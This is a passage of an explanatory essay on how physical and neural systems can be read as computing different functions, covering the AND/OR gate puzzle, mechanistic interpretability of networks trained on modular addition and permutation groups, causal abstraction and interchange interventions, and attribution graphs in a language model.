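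If the hamster's circuit sends its signal when one input is positive and the mouse's doesn't, the circuits behave differently, so the example as it stands is not quite a case of one circuit with two readings. An experimenter could discover the difference without looking outside the skull. Egan similarly says in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that how a device reacts to given inputs is an internal fact about it. The three-range gate repairs the example. Suppose both animals have one, but the hamster's muscles respond to middle and high outputs while the mouse's respond only to high ones. The gates are now identical, and the muscles' responses make the hamster's an OR gate and the mouse's an AND gate.

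Egan also argues that the outside facts in such cases are causal facts, not facts about what represents what. If so, the widened causal structure removes much of the indeterminacy, more than critics allow. In a pocket calculator, for example, the key marked 3 sets the adder's input wires to low, low, high, high, and the answer lights up the figure 8. To keep the inverted reading, someone would have to claim that the key marked 3 means 12, which conflicts with how people use that numeral.

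But links to the world don't always pick out one reading. For example, a machine could move eggs from two 15-slot boxes into an empty 31-slot rack, with sensors that set the adder's wires according to the eggs in each box. If the boxes hold 3 and 5 eggs, the output reads as 8, the number of eggs the rack will hold. On the inverted reading, the same run is 12 + 10 + 1 = 23, where 12 and 10 are the empty slots in the boxes before the move and 23 is the empty slots left in the rack afterwards. The inverted reading is also true of the boxes and rack on every run. Anything that correlates the wires with the eggs also correlates them with the empty slots.

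How the machine's output is used may help determine what its states represent. If a supplier uses it to see how many eggs would fill the rack, the states plausibly represent gaps, and if a cashier uses it to see how many eggs to charge for, they plausibly represent eggs. If it is used for both, there may be no single answer. Fresco and colleagues think this ambiguity may be useful rather than a defect, and speculate that brains save resources by using one structure for several tasks.

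A circuit's history and its present use can also imply different functions. Fresco asks what would happen if a surgeon swapped the circuits of the mouse and the hamster. A theory that ties function to evolutionary history might imply that the mouse's circuit still has the function of computing AND inside the hamster. A theory that also counts learning could imply that the circuit takes on a new function as the hamster adapts. Both theories can draw on the full causal story, but they differ on which part of it determines the meaning, and more causal detail wouldn't settle that.

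Including users has a similar limit. If the investigator describes them as people who read 8 as eight, the description already contains meanings. If the investigator describes them only as further physical systems, the question becomes what their brain states represent, which is a harder version of the same problem. Philosophers disagree about theories of mental content, and so about whether a physical account can answer that question.

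A method that examines only the chip can't determine the correct reading, even where the wider world settles which one is correct. Two identical chips can sit in machines that require opposite readings, so such a method can at most list the possibilities.

Purpose is the least settled of all, because a device can have more than one. If an engineer builds a half adder to do sums and a later owner uses it only to compare two switches, a complete history will include the engineer's plans and the owner's habits, but it won't settle whose purpose determines what counts as a fault.

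## Small trained networks whose every weight is known

Everyone agrees on how the gate that can be read as AND or OR behaves, but not on what it computes. Trained neural networks have produced a different disagreement, about how a network computes a function that is not in dispute because the task is simple arithmetic. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to read every weight, run every possible input and alter any internal value, yet groups with this access have published conflicting accounts of how the networks work.

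### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as a clock does with p = 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

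On their account, the network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

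It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, a full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2.

| Candidate | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
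| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but with a large modulus the margin is tiny. Modulo 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency usually scores badly on another. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

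Nanda and colleagues tested the account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its scores made its errors much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. This is good evidence that the periodic patterns cause the answers. It's weaker evidence about how the network computes the products in the identities, since a ReLU neuron only adds its inputs and replaces a negative total with 0.

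### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza. A pizza network starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. The line from the centre through that midpoint indicates the sum.

ReLU neurons can read the sum from the midpoint without multiplying anything. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe how, drawing on work by Yip and co-authors. Suppose each neuron adds a cosine for a to a cosine for b, both shifted by an angle φ. Over a full turn of φ,

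∫ cos(wc + 2φ) · ReLU[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] dφ ∝ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

A population of neurons with different shifts approximates the integral. The result is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, a clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, but a pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. Two inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the direction is hard to read. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that input pairs with a low score on one circle can have a high score on another.

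The clock and pizza procedures can produce the same answers through different internal steps, as the two half adders do. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention, the component that moves information between input positions, was fixed. Both added modulo 59. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as expected of the pizza procedure. They classed the standard network as a clock because its scores for correct answers depended much less on distance, but other networks fitted neither description.

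Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged that classification in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the totals that enter the ReLU neurons, one frequency at a time. A clock should produce a ring at this stage, and a pizza a filled disc. Both networks produced the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that a clock can't arise if each neuron adds one cosine for each input and the shifts of those cosines meet certain symmetry conditions. They report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

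If they are right, the 2023 clock account was wrong about a cause. The numbers are on circles and the scores are periodic, but the network hasn't yet added the angles when its neurons receive the inputs. However, the disc alone doesn't explain why one network's scores depend on distance so much more than the other's, so a shared shape at one stage isn't enough to show that both networks run the same algorithm.

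*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes the networks more broadly by comparing them to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 together determine its remainder modulo 91. They argue that each frequency narrows down the answer much as a remainder does, but only approximately when the modulus has no suitable factors. They predicted that the number of frequencies needed would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fitted this well. But they present the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same template, so showing that a network fits the template does not establish which causes operate inside it.

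The periodic part of the original account has held up best. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Matrices or cosets

Researchers disagree more sharply about networks that combine permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120, called their product. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The networks receive two permutations and must output their product, which, unlike a sum, can depend on their order.

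Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to groups, including groups of permutations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. They proposed that the network combines permutations a and b by looking up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplying them, and scoring each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

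Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They summarise the evidence for the matrix account: the scores correlate with the traces, the input and output weights act as a table of matrices, the neurons calculate the matrix product, and removing parts of the network shows that this circuit accounts for most of its performance. They found no sign of the table or the matrix multiplication, except in a one-dimensional case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

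They argue that the neurons detect cosets instead. A coset is a set of permutations produced by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed permutation. For example, the 24 permutations that move object 5 to position 1 form a coset. Suppose the first permutation moves object 5 to position j, and the second moves whatever is in position k to position 1. A typical neuron receives 2j − 6 from the first and 6 − 2k from the second, which add up to 2(j − k). The total is zero exactly when j = k, which is when the product moves object 5 to position 1. So if the neuron fires, the product is not in that coset. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

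Some of the evidence fits both accounts because the scores they describe can be equivalent. A candidate c can be scored by counting the objects that it moves to the same position as the true product does. This count is five if c is correct and at most three otherwise. It equals the number of these 25 cosets that contain both c and the true product. It also equals the trace of a five-by-five permutation matrix, which is one more than the trace in the four-dimensional representation that the networks often learn. A correlation between scores and traces therefore can't show whether the network multiplied any matrices.

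Stander and colleagues used interventions to test their account on 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the stored values for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' values | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% |

The last result is the most distinctive. The coset account predicts that an absolute-value activation will improve the network, because it lets one neuron respond to both positive and negative totals. The mean loss did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

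### Explanations turned into proofs

Wu and colleagues thought that both accounts had missed part of the mechanism, and they devised a way to measure how much. They turned each explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, even if the explanation is false. Always returning 0% would meet this requirement but be useless, while running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would give the exact accuracy without needing an explanation. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy with less computing than running every pair.

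The program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score in the idealised version, and the most the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 4, the real network must be right. If the possible reduction is 12, the program can't guarantee that the network is right for that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the program can guarantee a correct answer.

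Wu and colleagues also proposed a new account of the mechanism. In the four-dimensional representation, each permutation shuffles five evenly spaced points. For permutations of four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and these neurons together form a circuit. In the idealised version of the circuit, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer. If the circuit is right for one pair of inputs, it is therefore right for all of them, so the program can check it with a single run.

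They trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average. If |G| is the number of permutations and m the number of neurons, the work grows as m|G|³ for checking every input and m|G|² for the new program, so the saving should increase with larger groups. (These times leave out the researchers' work in finding the explanation.)

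The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the explanation, for instance because neurons were missing for some pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks with no known mismatch of this kind, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

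The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. It specifies which totals should be zero but not how large the others should be, so the program has to assume the worst possible values for those. The matrix account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work. Networks learn one four-dimensional representation of these permutations much more often than another, although the matrices are the same size. The common one needs five points and at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

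A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program, and an overly cautious translation can make the guarantee loose even if the explanation is correct. The guarantee is about accuracy, so even a tight one doesn't prove that no other account of the mechanism would do as well.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked as the coset account describes, and got results in the same direction. An explanation can therefore correctly predict the effects of a few coarse interventions and still be wrong about the mechanism.

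### Different meanings or mistaken causes

Most of this disagreement was about causes. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset work as having refuted the matrix account, and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Wu and colleagues' results partly support both accounts. In every network they examined, the neurons' weights matched entries from a single representation and were roughly constant on cosets. But the matrix account was probably wrong that the network multiplies matrices, and the coset account didn't fully explain how the neurons combine to give the answer. The weights were enough to expose these faults, so the difficulty was practical.

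In principle, these networks can also have more than one meaning, depending on how their inputs and outputs are labeled. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains networks to multiply modulo 113 and notes that the nonzero numbers under multiplication have the same structure as addition modulo 112, the cyclic group of order 112. Someone could therefore relabel the inputs and outputs of a network that adds modulo 112 so that it multiplies nonzero numbers modulo 113, as with the adder that multiplies modulo 17. The published dispute is about the steps between input and output, since the matrix and coset accounts use the same labels for both.

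## Neural networks that match many algorithms at once

The dispute over networks that combine permutations was mostly about causes, so researchers made progress by examining the networks' weights and running interventions. These methods work less well when several accounts predict the same effects. Researchers often test an account by checking whether the network responds to interventions as the proposed algorithm would, but one network can pass this test for many different algorithms. If the test is loose enough, the network can pass for every algorithm that gives the right answers.

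### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues' condition for two descriptions of one system is that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. The condition also applies when one description is simpler than the other. To match a network to a simpler algorithm, the investigator assigns each variable X of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a function π_X that turns the group's state into a value of X. Neurons outside the groups need not correspond to anything in the algorithm. If the condition holds for every intervention on these groups that has a translation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

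Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If each object is coded as 0 or 1, three XNOR gates can compute the answer. B1 is 1 if the objects in the first pair match, B2 is 1 if the objects in the second pair match, and the answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

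A small network can do the same job. Its first two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 if the first pair match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Neurons 3 and 4 treat the second pair in the same way. With p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

This is 0 if the pairs are alike and 0.01 if they aren't. In the translation, B1 is 1 when neurons 1 and 2 are equal, B2 is 1 when neurons 3 and 4 are equal, and C is 1 when y is 0.

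An interchange intervention tests the match by copying part of the network's state from its run on one input into its run on another. Here, the intervention copies the values of neurons 1 and 2.

| | First input | Second input | First input after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Neurons 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
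| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs "not alike" for both inputs but "alike" after the swap. The algorithm predicts this, because B1 and B2 are now both 0.

The match covers only states that some input can produce. No input sets neurons 1 and 2 both to 1. If someone forces them to that state, the translation maps that state to a matching pair, but the network treats the pair as different. The definition allows for this because π_X can be undefined for some states.

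### Alignment maps and how to score them

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, in two neurons as u = a + b and v = a − b. On one input a = 1 and b = 0, so u = 1 and v = 1. On another a = 0 and b = 1, so u = 1 and v = −1. Copying u from the second input to the first changes nothing, and copying v replaces both variables. To change a alone, an investigator has to convert the neurons into a and b, replace a with its value from the second input, and convert back, which sets both neurons to 0.

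The alignment map, φ, is a reversible function that does this conversion. It turns the state of a layer, h, into a list of coordinates, and the investigator assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. An interchange intervention on X computes φ(h) for both inputs, copies the coordinates for X from one list to the other, and applies φ⁻¹ to get a state from which the network can continue.

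Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Distributed alignment search trains φ to raise IIA, then measures it on held-out swaps. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the equality task, no grouping of the neurons matched the three-gate algorithm, but rotating a layer's state was enough to reveal a match.

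### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

An IIA of 100% would be strong evidence of how a network works if only one algorithm could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they wanted to know which simpler gates it combines. XOR can be computed as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), which have different intermediate values.

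Researchers can first look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated every neuron as a logic gate and were consistent from layer to layer, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

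Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for where the network might run it. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that used AND, OR and NOT and were shallow enough to fit in the network. They tested two algorithms on groups of neurons and found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, with an IIA of 100%. Together, the two approaches gave 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

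They didn't count interpretations of a circuit that merely swapped 0 and 1, so these results don't just repeat the problem of the gate that can be read as either AND or OR. One likely source of the multiple interpretations is that a neuron's activity can take many values, so what the neuron computes can depend on where the reader sets the threshold between "off" and "on", as with the gate that has three voltage ranges.

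When the hidden layers of networks trained on a single gate grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could each do those layers' part of the task.

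These counts exaggerate the disagreement about meaning, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the algorithm. The 85 circuits also only had to give the right outputs with the rest of the network removed, which tests behavioural faithfulness. The 159 mappings passed a stricter causal test, so it's more troubling that they include two different algorithms.

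Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve this, because a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to choose between two quite different explanations. They suggest requiring reasons for whatever an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one lets researchers predict and control the network well. Physicists accept something similar in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions.

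### Circuits that differ only on paper

Two circuits can contain different connections and still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in a sequence. For example, after A B C D and later A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and added a mixed control. They ran a program that removes connections that have little effect on the output. Three runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

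The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by similar mechanisms. Connections that the program found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one band could also replace those from another. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that several connections can do the same job, and that small differences in the inputs affect which ones the program keeps.

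To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, deleting components confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests detected that difference. For the copying task, however, the tests did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component.

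A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component that sends a signal in the circuit, not just the connections the program selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Some of the 85 XOR circuits may likewise be variants of one mechanism, which would make their number less worrying. But confirming this wouldn't help an investigator choose between two algorithms that fit the same network, because showing that two circuits are interchangeable doesn't show what either computes.

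### A map that fits every algorithm

The alignment maps so far have been simple, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
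- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for each variable to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

Under these conditions the network matches the algorithm on every interchange intervention, and so has an IIA of 100%.

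The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose the algorithm is the three-gate equality check, but the network solves the task differently. The inputs are countable, so the states they produce at a given layer are too, and each state can be given its own real number. The map turns each state into a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the state. The number assigned to B1 therefore identifies the input, and so determines whether the first pair match, even if the network never compares them.

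Copying the B1 number from input x′ into the list for input x usually produces a mixed list that corresponds to no state the network would otherwise reach, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused state. The proof uses a state that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer, which in this case is whether B1 on x′ equals B2 on x. There are uncountably many such states and only countably many are in use, so one is always available.

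The network gives the correct output after the swap because the map has already computed the answer. The network only turns a specially selected state into an output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared linear maps with reversible neural networks, which can represent much more complicated functions.

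For the equality task, the network had three layers and was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the IIA of the equality algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which made its variables seem easier to find in earlier layers. With the more powerful maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent difference disappeared. These maps reached more than 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

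The language task gave a more extreme result. The model reads a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" and must predict "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and IIA reached 100% at every size with random weights. The most complex map had a near-perfect IIA from the start of training, although the largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

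These untrained models fail the theorem's last condition because they can't do the task. If someone copied in a value from the same input, φ and φ⁻¹ would cancel and the model would give its usual output. The model's success on the swaps must therefore depend on what the map has learned.

Training a map didn't always work. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and computes the answer from it in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about as good as guessing. A powerful map could exceed 99% on its own training data with only 1,000 examples, but couldn't exceed 55% with 1.28 million. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function the proof describes.

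### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's answer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a set of states by fixed rules. A rock's physical state, for example, changes slightly from one moment to the next, so we can make it run an automaton that alternates between P and Q just by labeling its successive states P, Q, P, Q.

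David Chalmers answered that a computational state has several components, and that a physical system implements the computation only if the causal relations among its parts match the relations among those components. The labels on the rock don't meet this requirement because, like the pattern in Searle's wall, they record only what happened, not what would have happened under other conditions.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Each variable has its own coordinate, and the network gives the right output for every combination of swaps, so the match has both the parts and the what-if relations that the rock lacked. But the theorem is also narrower than Putnam's argument, because it applies only to systems that already give the algorithm's outputs, which excludes most rocks.

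The parts in the theorem are coordinates that the map constructs. One could follow Chalmers more strictly and accept only groups of actual neurons as parts. The theorem would then no longer apply, but this restriction would also rule out the simple network that stores a + b and a − b, even though a and b are easy to recover from it.

### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence suggests that these track what a network has learned. On the language task, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

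The restriction is reasonable only if networks store variables linearly, and some don't. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the direction of an internal vector stored a symbol while its size stored the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Sutter and colleagues count the circle on which language models place the days of the week as non-linear, whereas Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but with more than one dimension.

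Even where assuming linearity is reasonable, it doesn't leave just one explanation. Méloux and colleagues searched only groups of neurons, with no rotation, and still found perfect mappings for two algorithms.

The map should also keep working on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised particular cases. But their maps did work on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary test set isn't enough to expose the problem.

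Geiger and colleagues consider generalisation the main reason to care which algorithm a system uses. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-gate method should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. Huang and co-authors found that using linear maps to locate causal variables in a language model helped predict whether the model would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

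One could also require the map to translate without doing any of the computing. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows why this matters. Gate D1 checks whether the first pair match, but no other gate uses its output. Gate D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part of the circuit checks the second pair separately. Yet a map can compute B2 as D1 XNOR D2, and with that map the circuit implements the three-gate algorithm. To set B1 to 0, an investigator has to hold D1 at 0 and rewire D2 to output whether the second pair differ, regardless of the first pair.

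Many people would say that this circuit uses a different method, but it's hard to specify exactly how much computation a map should be allowed to do. XNOR isn't linear in ordinary arithmetic, so a ban on non-linear maps would exclude this map. In the arithmetic of single bits, however, where 1 + 1 = 0, XNOR just adds its two inputs and 1.

A practical check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the map still scores high, it can produce the result without any trained mechanism in the network. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal states. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network has learned. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit this but never agreed on one.

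Geiger and colleagues would not exclude any of these maps from the definition of implementation. An investigator can use even a contrived map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and they think that is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every such claim explains much, since a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

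### What a passed test says about meaning

If the map is unrestricted, perfect IIA shows that putting the network into suitable states can make its outputs follow the algorithm. This is a causal fact, but it gives almost no information about how the network normally works.

The result is much stronger evidence about the network if the investigator chose a simple kind of map beforehand, the map works on inputs of a new kind, and the same procedure fails on untrained networks. We can then reasonably say that the algorithm describes causes operating inside the network, at least for states that inputs can produce, and we can say what some of those states represent. In the equality network, neurons 3 and 4 carry information about whether the second pair matches, the network uses that information, and forcing those neurons into the wrong state can make it answer incorrectly.

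This content depends on what the inputs and outputs mean, which Geiger and colleagues assume from the start. They take the last two inputs to stand for, say, facial expressions, but the network would have the same IIA if those inputs stood for the positions of two switches. The test therefore can't show what the whole system is about or what it is for.

An imperfect score can be explained in two ways. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as if they matched. It may be running the equality algorithm but misrepresenting that pair, or it may be running a slightly different algorithm perfectly. The second explanation fits the network's causal structure better. As Geiger and colleagues point out, an investigator who prefers the first needs another reason, such as that the equality algorithm is simpler or that a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it.

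When several algorithms pass, the network's causal structure can rule one out only if its map fails on new inputs. In that case, the ambiguity came from limited testing, because the weights already determined how the network would respond. If all of the maps keep working, each algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on its own variables. Choosing one as the network's real method then requires a standard for what counts as a good map, which the causal structure doesn't provide.

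## Language models: causal graphs and the labels put on them

Researchers trained the equality network for a single task, so they could list the algorithms it might be running. A language model handles too many tasks for such a list, so researchers first have to find its working parts and then name them. They may find real causes but give them misleading names, or they may describe a state in sensible words without checking what it does.

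### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others and to the output on one prompt. A language model's attention layers move information between words, and its layers of neurons process the information at each word. A diagram of neurons would be hard to read because single neurons often respond to many unrelated things.

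The researchers therefore train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, read the model's state at one layer and contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones. If y_ℓ is the real output of the neurons at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's version, training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features off at any moment. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The formula has no term for readability, but many features respond to something a person can name.

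Next, the researchers adapt the substitute to one prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the values the model used on that prompt and add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the neurons' output. The substitute now gives exactly the model's output, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Feature s contributes

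A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

to feature t, where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If s has activity 2 and the connection has strength 1.5, the contribution is 3. If the only other contribution is −1, t receives a total of 2 and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

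People then name the features by reading passages that activate them and checking which words they make the model more likely to produce. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped features by hand. For a prompt that the model completed with the acronym DAG, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's initial D mattered for that prompt. The grouping therefore reflects a judgement about the prompt as well as the features.

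### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first, and the graph suggested that it did some of both. One path led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote the word "Austin", while another bypassed the "Texas" features.

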